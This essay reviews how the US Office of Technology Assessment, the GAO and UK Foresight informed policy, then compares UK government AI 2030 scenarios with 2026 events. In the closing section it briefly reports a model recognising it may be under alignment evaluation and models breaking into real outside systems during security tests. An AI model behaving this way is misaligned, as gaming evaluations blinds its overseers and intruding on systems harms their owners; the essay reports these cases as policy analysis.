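However, Congress had already noticed the gap. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Robert Kastenmeier introduced their privacy bills in September 1985, the month before the Office of Technology Assessment published its study. A companion volume lists Kastenmeier's own subcommittee among the committees that requested the work. The study gave the legislation's supporters an authoritative account of the problem and probably helped them, but they might well have succeeded without it.

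The study was therefore accurate and useful but gave little lead time. It also did not require the office to predict anything, because the law was already out of date in 1985.

The office had named cordless telephones among the problems, but Congress did not protect the radio link between a cordless handset and its base in the 1986 act. It added that protection only in 1994, in a law that mainly dealt with wiretaps on digital networks. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age*, the office then checked how telephone companies and the police were carrying out the 1994 law. It published the results in July 1995, two months before it closed.

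This work is the closest the office came to monitoring the erosion of oversight. The wiretapping rules had stayed in place while people moved their conversations to media the rules did not cover. The office looked for that problem because a subcommittee asked it to, and might not have studied it until much later if Kastenmeier had taken no interest in electronic mail.

### Missile defence in 1984

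In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. In April 1984 the office published a background paper on whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote it under contract. According to The New Atlantis, he concluded that such a defence was very unlikely to work as advertised, and that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

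The Reagan administration objected to the office's paper on missile defence. Critics accused the office of bias and of revealing defence secrets, though Kunkle reports that the secrecy charges did not hold up. Gibbons, the office's director, asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

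The office returned to missile defence twice. Its 1985 study was fuller and more cautious than its first, but still gave supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative little hope. In 1988 the office concluded in a third report, about 900 pages long in its classified version, that a defence could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of the incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats in Congress used the report to argue for a smaller programme, and the Clinton administration ended the initiative in 1993.

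Carter's judgement has held up well, but a sceptical forecast like this can help make itself come true. If Congress cuts a programme because experts say it will fail, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Some evidence suggests that money was not the only obstacle. The Pentagon later spent about $5 billion on a laser carried by a Boeing 747. The laser destroyed a test missile in 2010, but in a war the aircraft would have had to fly dangerously close to the launch site, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme the following year.

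Carter also wrote the paper quickly, partly by working without the usual advisory panel and consultation, so it appeared early enough to influence a debate that continued for another nine years. But skipping those steps made the office easier to attack, since it could not point to a panel of people from both sides who had helped shape the work. Many Republicans still resented the office over the paper a decade later.

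### Offshore energy in 1976

The office's early study of energy projects off the coasts of New Jersey and Delaware looks less successful in hindsight. In 1976 oil companies wanted to drill there, and planners were considering deepwater ports for supertankers. A New Jersey utility had ordered nuclear power stations that would float on barges a few miles out to sea.

A *Christian Science Monitor* editorial praised the Office of Technology Assessment for "blowing the whistle" on a possible environmental disaster. The newspaper wrote that the country was "entering a new era of extensive offshore development" and had neither the laws nor the foresight to cope. Representative George Brown, a member of the office's board, quoted the editorial as an example of what such studies could do for Congress, in a letter printed in the office's *Technology Assessment in Business and Government* (1977).

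The utility cancelled its floating power stations off New Jersey in 1978 because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than it had expected. Oil companies drilled in the area from 1978 to 1984 and found some gas, but not enough to be worth producing. Nobody built the supertanker port.

The warning about the power stations was a false alarm in the strict sense, because the electricity market, rather than any action by Congress, kept the danger from materialising. The newspaper was overconfident, since the office had studied what would happen if companies carried out their plans and had not claimed that they would. But an assessment of a technology's effects is of little use if the technology never arrives, and the office seems to have relied too much on developers' expectations. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament made a similar mistake about hydrogen and carbon capture.

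Of these three studies, the one on offshore energy came closest to what Congress had asked for in 1972, because it considered the effects of a technology that nobody had yet built. The 1985 study described an existing gap in the law, and the 1984 study responded to a presidential speech. Three cases out of about 750 products can't show how often the office was right, and nobody seems to have checked the rest systematically.

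### The office's own assessment

In 1992 Gibbons let five of his staff critically review the office's policy analysis. They reported their results in an internal document, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993).

The team read 18 reports, two from each of the office's nine programmes. Two people read each report, and the team rated it on several measures from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The team also consulted 17 current and former congressional staff, ten outside experts and five former project directors. Programme managers had nominated the reports as examples of good analysis, so the ratings probably overstate the usual quality of the office's work. The team chose not to consider what happened after publication, so the ratings don't measure whether the office's predictions came true or its advice changed any laws.

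The 18 reports took 26 months on average, and some took over three years. Each Congress lasts only two years, so a committee that requested a study in January might not receive it until after the next election. Congressional staff complained that they couldn't get answers while they were writing legislation. But the team also found laws that clearly drew on reports from as much as five years earlier.

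The office completed some studies relatively quickly. A report on exploring the moon and Mars took about six months, and one on the fuel economy of cars took 15 months with only one person working on it. Both project directors had run several assessments before and already knew something about the subject.

The team was harshest about the policy options, which were supposed to be the office's main product. Eight of the 18 reports contained little or no analysis of what the options would achieve, what they would cost or what side effects they might have. Asked how they had developed their options, project directors most often answered "brainstorming by the staff" and "project director sitting and thinking". Congressional staff were almost unanimous that options without analysis were not worth including.

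The team also compared reports that started from a problem, such as how to move hazardous materials safely, with reports that started from a technology, such as sequencing the human genome:

| | Starting from a problem (13 reports) | Starting from a technology (5 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the problem and its context | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Analysis of the options | 3.0 | 2.3 |

The team suggested that analysts may find it easier to understand current problems than to anticipate future ones. Five reports are too few to prove this, and the team did not claim otherwise. But the result is uncomfortable for an office that Congress set up to anticipate the effects of technology.

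The evidence on institutional analysis was mixed. The office used this term for describing how government bodies and other organisations help cause and solve a problem. Some of the outside experts thought the office did this poorly. The team disagreed and gave the 18 reports in its sample an average of about 4 out of 5, though the experts may have been thinking of weaker reports outside the sample.

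Even a rating of 4 might not mean much for monitoring oversight, because an analyst can correctly describe an inspectorate's legal duties without checking whether it still has enough inspectors. The team's account does not suggest that it rated reports on that kind of check.

### Early warning or answers to order

Harold Brown, the chair of the office's advisory council, resigned in 1975 because he was disappointed that the office was concentrating on immediate problems instead of the long-term effects of technology "before those effects are upon us". Under Daddario's original plan, the council's outside scientists and other experts would have alerted Congress to new dangers.

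The board had sidelined the council almost immediately. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute in his health subcommittee. The council was not due to meet for another month, so the board approved the study without waiting for its advice. Kunkle sees this as the start of a pattern in which committee chairs chose the subjects and consulted outside experts only afterwards.

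The second director, Russell Peterson, tried to restore the early-warning role. He and his staff drew up a list of priorities, based partly on suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders, which included subjects such as water supply, food and disease prevention. The advisory council was delighted, but board members who also chaired committees were not, because every study on the list would use staff they wanted for their own requests. Senator Orrin Hatch objected to the inclusion of population growth and contraception. Peterson left in 1979, after less than a year and a half.

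Gibbons, who succeeded him, made the office more responsive to committees and much more secure. The office still did some anticipatory work. It regularly surveyed committees about what they would need next, and its staff sometimes informally suggested subjects to congressional aides, who could then turn them into official requests.

Blair, who worked under Gibbons, thinks this compromise sometimes produced real foresight. His best example, in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, is a 1980s study of competition in the electricity industry. Many utilities warned that the power system would collapse if Congress deregulated it. The office found that deregulation was technically feasible if Congress did it carefully, and later events largely confirmed this. Blair also mentions early work on climate change and biotechnology.

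The office could also identify a problem early even when it was responding to a request. In 1983 it reviewed research on the polygraph, or lie detector, for a congressional committee and found no scientific case for using it to screen employees. Congress restricted such screening by private employers in 1988, relying partly on the office's findings. The review gave Congress a reasonable lead time of five years before the law, although the polygraph itself was decades old.

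Kunkle seems to be right about how the office chose its subjects. Even Blair wrote in 1994 that committees almost totally determined its activities. His examples show that the office could look ahead once it had a subject. Relying on committees for subjects is still a serious limitation for detecting a slow decline in oversight, because a committee that has not noticed the decline has no reason to ask about it.

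### The closure in 1995

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending. They stopped funding the office, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Critics argued that it was slow, duplicated others' work and favoured Democrats.

The criticism that the office was too slow is the best supported, since its own staff had confirmed it two years earlier. Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that reports too often came well after Congress had made its decision. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, replied that the office worked on "termites in the basement" rather than the "wolf at the door". Some subjects come back to Congress every few years, so a late report can be useful the next time. The National Academies, which several critics proposed as a substitute, often took even longer.

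Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that removed the funding, conceded that the office had done a good job but argued that science staff at the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. This was only partly true. The service answers hundreds of thousands of questions a year, and one employee who had worked in both places recalled that anything lasting about two weeks used to count as "a major project". The accounting office mostly examined existing programmes. Neither routinely brought opposing interests together for a study lasting a year and a half.

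The charge of bias is harder to judge. In 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, saying Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". Peterson then stopped board members from placing their own aides on the staff, which removed the most obvious cause for complaint. The missile defence reports revived the suspicion of bias, although Blair insists they dealt with a technical question and answered it correctly.

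The 1993 assessment offers some evidence of a subtler bias. The team found mostly minor lapses of objectivity in roughly a third of the 18 reports it read, and only three of the reports included options for reducing the federal government's role. The team heard no complaints that the office consistently took one party's side. But a conservative who read many of the reports and found mainly proposals for federal action could reasonably have concluded that the office was not neutral.

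None of these complaints was new in 1995, so they don't fully explain why Congress closed the office when it did. Blair thinks symbolism and a lack of allies in Congress mattered more. The office cost about $20 million a year, roughly 1% of Congress's budget, and closing it let the new leaders announce that they had abolished an entire agency. The office had spent twenty years serving committee chairs, but those chairs lost their posts after the election, and many of the new members hardly knew it existed. A proposal to move much of its staff and budget to the Congressional Research Service failed.

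Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### Its successor at the Government Accountability Office

Congress gradually gave part of the Office of Technology Assessment's work to its auditor, the General Accounting Office, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. The GAO carried out a trial assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and had published 16 technology assessments by the end of 2019. The Office of Technology Assessment often published more than that in a single year, though its totals include shorter studies.

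In 2019 the GAO set up a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, with plans to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. The team assesses technologies for Congress, gives committees technical advice, audits federal science programmes and tests new methods of auditing. It also publishes two-page explanations of emerging technologies, which members are more likely to read. (One congressman reportedly asked whether the older office's one-page summaries could be double-spaced.)

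Blair doubts that the GAO has matched his old office's peer review and access to outside experts. The GAO's role in early warning is also uncertain. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management, found that no agency expressly took responsibility for producing horizon scans for Congress, but it saw the GAO's existing efforts as a foundation to build on.

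The GAO's background in auditing may be useful for overseeing AI. In 2021 it published an AI accountability framework with questions that auditors can ask about an agency's governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor who asked the same questions every year could find out whether officials had gradually stopped checking a system.

In April 2025 the GAO also published a study of the environmental and human effects of generative AI. It listed risks such as unsafe output, poor data privacy and a lack of accountability, but found it difficult to reach definite conclusions about them because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. The GAO now depends on private companies for facts about AI, much as Congress depended on executive agencies for facts before it set up the Office of Technology Assessment.

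## Whether UK Foresight changed decisions

Evaluators of the UK's Foresight programme have mainly studied what happened after its reports were published, which staff at the Office of Technology Assessment left out when they reviewed their own reports in 1993. The evaluators found that one Foresight project clearly helped to change national policy and spending, a few had smaller effects, and several made little difference to government.

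### From sector panels to single projects

The government started the programme in 1994 as Technology Foresight. It set up 15 expert panels, each covering a different sector. According to Design Week's *Showing little foresight*, the work cost £1.6 million and the organisers canvassed more than 10,000 people.

Supporters mainly praised the contacts people made through Foresight. In *Technology Foresight* (1995), the Royal Society's council named wider networking as the major benefit so far. At a meeting in July 2000, one speaker wondered how much the first round had influenced government spending (Foundation for Science and Technology, 2000).

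The trade secretary ordered a review. Enderby (2001) welcomed it on behalf of the Royal Society and again listed networking among the benefits. Sir David King, the government's new Chief Scientific Adviser, replaced the panels with separate projects on topics such as flooding and obesity. The Government Office for Science, which the Chief Scientific Adviser heads, still runs such Foresight projects.

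### Eight projects and fifty interviews

In 2008 a team at the London School of Economics evaluated eight projects that Foresight had completed since 2002. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) drew on about fifty interviews, an online survey, and searches for mentions of the projects on websites and in the press. Foresight commissioned the review and at first kept it confidential.

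| Project | Impact rating | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding (2004) | Major in most sectors | Helped shape a national strategy and a rise in spending |
| Tackling Obesities (2007) | Major in most sectors | Informed a cross-government strategy |
| Infectious Diseases (2006) | Major but uneven | £1.5 million for a handheld device to diagnose plant and animal diseases |
| Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs (2005) | Major but uneven | No specific change in policy |
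| Cognitive Systems (2002) | Moderate in some sectors | New funding for academic research |
| Intelligent Infrastructure (2006) | Moderate in some sectors | Possible influence on a transport research programme |
| Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention (2004) | Moderate in some sectors | Influence on a university research programme |
| Electromagnetic Spectrum (2004) | Low or uncertain | Some influence on professional debate |

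These ratings mix attention with effect. Brain Science ranks above Cognitive Systems largely because government websites mentioned it fairly often, although the evaluators struggled to find anything specific it had changed. One interviewee recalled "a fanfare and then it went flat". The obesity report had collected 89 press mentions, more than any other project, but it was seven months old when the team delivered its review, so nobody could yet know whether it would have a lasting effect.

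The evaluators also compared the flooding report with one on flood defences by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Government websites mentioned the Foresight report far more often, but the comparison is unfair because it had been out for four years and the audit report for less than one. Mentions may also be weak evidence of influence, since local authorities seemed to have done little more with the flooding report than post it on their websites.

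The measures sometimes contradicted each other. Survey respondents thought the projects had little effect on charities, but web searches showed that charities were among the organisations that cited the projects most. The evaluators suspected that the respondents, who were mostly academics, didn't know much about charities.

Flooding was the only one of the eight subjects where the team found that Foresight had played a significant part in changing the Treasury's budget plans.

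### How the flooding project reached the budget

The flooding researchers began with weather such as storm surges and heavy rain. They traced how the water would travel through rivers, streets and defences, then estimated the damage it would do to people and property. They repeated the analysis for four scenarios, each combining a different climate with a different kind of society and economy.

If policy stayed the same, flood risk would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 20 by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. Dunleavy and colleagues report that annual losses could reach £27 billion in the worst case, but that a mix of engineering and other measures could hold them to about £2 billion. The project estimated that the country would have to spend an average of £1 billion to £2 billion a year on rivers and coasts over the next fifty years to keep risk at its current level.

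The team published its results in April 2004. Eleven months later the environment department, Defra, published a national strategy, *Making Space for Water*, which adopted the idea of combining flood walls with softer measures such as financial incentives. In 2007 the Treasury cited the project when it announced that annual spending on floods and coastal erosion would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11.

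Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *From flood science to flood policy*, looked at the project's legacy about seven years on. They searched for citations, collected policy documents that mentioned the project, and wrote to 23 people and organisations in the field. They received 15 replies, some of which covered more than one recipient. All the respondents saw significant strengths in the project, and a Defra official wrote that it had "undoubtedly led to greater government funding for floods". Most complaints were about the length and density of the reports, though one respondent thought the work had cost too much.

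The study was only partly independent. Two Oxford researchers who had not worked on the flooding project carried out the searches and the survey, and one of them was an author of the paper. But another author, Evans, had led the project. The researchers chose whom to survey in consultation with the Government Office for Science, which sponsors Foresight. A third author drafted one of the favourable replies on behalf of a climate committee.

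The citation counts also depend heavily on where one looks. In databases of academic work, the flooding reports had 81 citations and the one on infectious diseases had five. On Google, the flooding reports had 12,300 and the disease report had 33,800, probably because "infectious diseases" is a common phrase. An evaluator could make either project look far more influential than the other by choosing which count to use.

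### What would have happened anyway

The government was already changing its approach to floods before the project began. A 1993 strategy had set out the need for more long-term planning, and serious floods in 2000 had alarmed ministers. Defra and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001, and the Foresight team borrowed some of their models. More severe floods came in the summer of 2007, shortly before the Treasury's announcement.

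Dunleavy and colleagues asked officials which parts of the strategy had come from Foresight. Several independently mentioned the scale of investment. One said that Foresight was "30 to 40 per cent significant" among the sources for the strategy. That percentage doesn't justify crediting the project with £60 million to £80 million of the extra £200 million a year, because the increase can't be divided among its causes in this way. If ministers would have acted only with both the floods and Foresight's figures in front of them, each was necessary for the whole increase.

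Another official said that without Foresight the department would have done a less thorough job but "would have eventually got round to it". Penning-Rowsell and colleagues similarly concluded from the documents and replies that the project made the change in policy easier to justify and gave it momentum, but did not create it.

Neither study had a comparison group. An evaluator could have compared flooding with a similar risk that had no Foresight project, such as drought, or asked Defra in 2002 to record its expected spending for the next ten years. Without such a comparison, the increase in spending is good evidence that the project contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

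The effect on spending also had limits. One respondent told Penning-Rowsell and colleagues in 2010 that the government had not kept to the project's funding figures in its recent cuts. The project's influence also does not show that its forecasts were right. Most concern the 2080s, and a government official told the evaluators in 2008 that flood protection would probably cost twice as much as Foresight had predicted.

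### Why participants' accounts flatter a programme

Much of the evidence in both studies comes from people who worked on the projects or used the results, and many of them stood to gain if Foresight had a good reputation. Academics told Dunleavy and colleagues that taking part had brought them research grants, publications and access to senior officials. One said it gave "an extra couple of points on your card" when applying for funding.

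Participants also see the programme's contribution more clearly than the other influences on a decision. A researcher who remembers presenting a finding and later reading something similar in a government strategy may not know that officials had heard the same advice from others. In flooding, some experts worked on both the project and the strategy, and could have brought the same ideas to the strategy without Foresight.

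The evaluators' checks show how misleading such accounts can be. One researcher on Intelligent Infrastructure, a project about future transport, said the transport department had built the project's scenarios into its business planning, but the evaluators could not find anyone at the department to confirm this. Researchers also described work with local authorities, but the web search found no mention of the project on any council's site. Staff spoke enthusiastically about the project's reception, yet it had only three press mentions, all in specialist publications.

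A programme that relies on its participants to judge its influence will usually look better than it should, because people who lost interest are harder to find and have less to say. Interviewees don't always exaggerate, though. Some were scathing about Foresight, including one who said, "To a lot of people, Foresight is a joke." Officials may also give a project too little credit. One interviewee thought it was probably good that Defra believed it was coming up with the ideas itself.

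### The Day review and the "echo chamber"

By 2012 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Jeremy Heywood, was worried that the government's long-term thinking was disjointed. Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reviewed horizon scanning across government, and his report appeared in January 2013. The real problem, he found, was that officials made little use of the work, rather than the shortage of trained people he had expected.

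Day told MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2013) that scanners often chose their own subjects, had no particular customer and wrote reports that potential users could not understand. They then threw the results "over the wall" to policy officials without following them up. He said the defence ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* was of the highest quality, but most of the rest of government "hadn't the faintest idea it existed". The ministry's list of strategies informed by the series is therefore less impressive, since many of those strategies came from defence and security.

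The government responded to the review with a new programme in the Cabinet Office. Heywood led a group of permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, who commissioned work and challenged the results. Day chaired a second group, made up of directors, and networks of officials from different departments did the scanning. Day cited an academic's estimate that governments had tried to revive this kind of work nine or ten times since the 1950s and failed every time. Day proposed to review the new attempt every year and judge it by its impact on policy and strategy. This was a sensible test, although the programme's own secretariat would probably have carried it out.

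When Day gave evidence in December 2013, the programme had published nothing, and neither of the two senior groups had a member from outside government. The network on emerging technologies represented 22 bodies, all within government. In May 2014 the committee reported "substantial weaknesses" in the programme, including secrecy, poor planning and a lack of ministerial oversight. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, called the programme "little more than an echo chamber for Government views", according to the UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014).

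The government defended itself in a reply printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014). It said the technology network had consulted the Royal Society, the engineering firm Arup and the oil company BP, among others, and that a symposium in February had attracted more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. Miller's phrase was therefore a little unfair, since outsiders did contribute. But the groups that were supposed to challenge the work included only officials.

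The government accepted some of the committee's recommendations, promising a web page and more outside advice. It refused to publish minutes, saying officials needed to speculate freely, and rejected a regular review of scanning in every department. The achievements it listed for the first year were mainly further analysis, such as a study of "big data", and a new group of directors to consider shortages of natural resources. These may have been useful but fall short of Day's own test. Research Professional News reported that in November Miller accused the government of "serious weakness" in its response.

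In March 2014, before the committee reported, Heywood merged the Cabinet Office's separate scanning team with the Government Office for Science's Horizon Scanning Centre, and the merged team took over the programme. The committee also wanted the whole Government Office for Science to move from the business department to the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Science cuts could undermine evidence-based policy, MPs warn* reports that MPs later repeated the request. They believed Foresight's work was excellent but had relatively little impact because the office was too far from the centre of government.

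Location can't be the main explanation, though, because the same office, in the same trade department, produced both the flooding report and the electromagnetic spectrum report, which had the least impact of the eight.

In 2022 the Government Office for Science called the Day review's recommendations influential. This is the office's own judgement of advice on how officials should scan, and it does not cover what ministers did with the results.

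### What the influential projects had in common

Each of the three projects with the clearest results in government had a department ready to take it on. Defra took up flooding and infectious diseases, and the health department took up obesity. The spectrum project had no clear owner, and one interviewee said the follow-up had mostly "fallen between the boards". A single owner can also narrow a project. The obesity researchers had described a problem involving food, transport and town planning, but responsibility for it fell mainly to the health department.

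Timing also mattered. The flooding report appeared while Defra was preparing its strategy, and the obesity report came out three months before the government's obesity plan. Such timing favours projects on problems ministers have already noticed. Cognitive Systems, which studied how brain science and computing might develop together, was the closest of the eight to AI. It was early, in 2002, but government had no obvious use for it at the time, and one of its researchers remarked that "the corridors of power are far away".

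The flooding team also gave officials cost and benefit figures to use in negotiations with the Treasury. Other projects produced scenarios that few people outside the workshops seem to have read. But figures that affect a budget attract political pressure. One person told Dunleavy and colleagues that the flooding results were "deliberately confusing" to avoid alarming the Treasury.

Outside challenge seems to have mattered much less to whether officials used a project. The flooding papers carried a notice that they had not been peer reviewed. According to Penning-Rowsell and colleagues, hardly anyone contested the findings, perhaps because almost every flood researcher in Britain had taken part. Outside challenge is still worth having because it can expose mistakes, but it may make a project less persuasive.

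Eight projects are too few to separate these influences, especially since evaluators looked for them after they knew which projects had succeeded. The flooding team also benefited from King's personal support and from findings that threatened no important group. As Penning-Rowsell and colleagues put it, "More flooding meant more budget!" A warning about AI oversight might be less welcome, because it could embarrass the ministry best placed to act on it, for example if a scan found that the ministry's officials had stopped reading the decisions they signed.

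## The UK government's AI scenarios compared with events

The Government Office for Science has written two sets of scenarios about AI in 2030. It developed the first in 2023 and published the second in June 2026. Neither set gives probabilities, but AI has advanced so fast that both can already be compared with events.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as work done quickly for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. The text dates from January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025.

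The team listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It described two extreme outcomes for each by 2030. Access, for example, might be "controlled", with big technology firms running the main systems, or "open", with start-ups and volunteers running their own. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, far too many to discuss in a workshop.

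The office narrowed down the 32 possible futures with morphological analysis, which checks which values of several variables could plausibly occur together. The team compared outcomes two at a time instead of judging each future as a whole. The five uncertainties form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, which gives 40 combinations to check. Ruling out one combination removes the eight futures that contain it, because the other three uncertainties each have two possible outcomes (2³ = 8).

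The office does not name the combinations it removed, but its notes on which outcomes fit together show how one could be ruled out. One possible combination is lower capability, open access, less safe systems, lower use and higher global cooperation. The first four fit together well. The experts thought that slow progress would let open-source developers catch up, that authorities would find open systems harder to monitor, and that people would avoid systems they did not trust. The fifth fits poorly because the experts thought countries would find it difficult to cooperate while access was uncontrolled. An analyst who judged open access and higher cooperation incompatible would remove this future and the seven others that combine them. Changing the fifth outcome to lower cooperation gives a coherent future, fairly close to the one the office called AI "Wild West".

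These checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them to help the office choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the office then scored each uncertainty from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Open access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
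| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The consistency checks seem to have been fairly loose. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, yet the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario has the highest possible scores for both capability and openness. That may have been a sensible way to add variety, but without a list of the rejected pairs, nobody outside the office can repeat or challenge the elimination.

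### What the first set covered and missed

The most impressive passage, in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, describes evaluators who cannot tell whether a powerful system is safe or is behaving well because it recognises that it is being tested. By December 2026 this was a practical problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was tested and in 96% of cases considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Researchers had discussed the possibility before 2023, so the office did not discover it, but an official who read the scenario in early 2024 had nearly three years to commission tests that would still work on such a system.

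The Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario was half right. In it, AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves hijack other people's data and computers because they put their goal ahead of any damage they cause. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases of similar behaviour, in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests and pursued their tasks recklessly. But the scenario attributed this behaviour to open-source developers in the late 2020s, while these models belonged to a leading company and the incidents happened in 2026. A minister who had prepared only for open-source agents would not have been prepared for these cases.

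Each scenario also has "turning points" for 2025, which are the easiest parts to check. In AI "Wild West", authoritarian states begin selling cheap and capable AI around the world. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system in January 2025 that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and China went on to lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AI Disappoints, investors pull out and cause a brief financial crisis, but external funding for AI companies more than tripled in 2025. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a shortage of data centres leads developers to build narrow systems for particular jobs, whereas the leading companies continued to build general ones.

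The five 2023 scenarios largely left out mathematics. The office described it as something AI could do only to a limited extent, and the scientific breakthroughs in the scenarios are in fields such as medicine, energy and materials. None of them includes the US government's shift in priority from safety to growth, which the office later listed among the main changes since 2023.

By late 2026, elements of three different scenarios had appeared: a race between laboratories, careless agents and cheap Chinese systems. The office had said that the real future would probably contain elements of all five scenarios, which is reasonable but makes the set almost impossible to refute.

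### Six uncertainties and five-point scales

The Government Office for Science produced *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It rewrote all the evidence but kept most of the structure from the first set of scenarios. It added job losses as a sixth uncertainty because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. It also renamed "safety" as "security".

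The five-point scales now run from the lowest to the highest outcome the office considers plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of mid-2026. Six scales with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office does not report a new round of elimination. Four of the five scenarios derive from earlier ones, and the fifth, Augmented Growth, is new.

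| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements. An annex to the same report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

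### Mathematics and the two slow scenarios

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, but is still "limited at producing novel insights". Such systems also "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", according to the office's definition of the lowest capability score.

In mathematics this was out of date within four months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three, which had a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). According to *New Math from OpenAI* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so people did little to guide it.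 Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). In November OpenAI released solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026).

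The proof of the local smoothing conjecture conflicts with the two scenarios' claim about novel insights, because specialists had been trying to prove the conjecture for 35 years and a proof must have contained an idea they lacked. The conflict remains even though the Government Office for Science counts parts of mathematics among the fields where a computer can check answers, and AI already beats experts in such fields in both scenarios. The timing adds to the problem, since progress in both scenarios slows only after 2028. AI therefore improves for two more years and is still less inventive in 2030 than it was in October 2026.

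Other parts of the two scenarios are still possible. People chose the 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on about 9% of them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The two scenarios also expect people to stay ahead on open-ended tasks. In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, the best result in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) was 41.3%. At the end of 2026, AI was therefore well past the slow scenarios in mathematics but had not quite reached the middle ones in ordinary paid work.

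Open Frontier also depends on open-weight models catching up with the leading models, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Such a delay would make Open Frontier less likely, though the scenario allows for export controls.

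The office could improve Slow Burn by keeping the slow adoption but replacing the weak AI with very capable AI. The office accepts that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption, for instance if laws or habits slow its uptake, but none of its five scenarios describes this. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. After the autumn of 2026, the lack of a scenario in which most organisations use very capable AI cautiously looks like an important omission.

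### The defence of scenarios as tools for thinking

The office says its scenarios are not predictions, so the comparison above may seem to miss their purpose. They are meant to make officials consider futures they would otherwise ignore. On this view, the passage about AI recognising tests succeeded whether or not anyone thought this likely, because it introduced a question that evaluators later had to answer.

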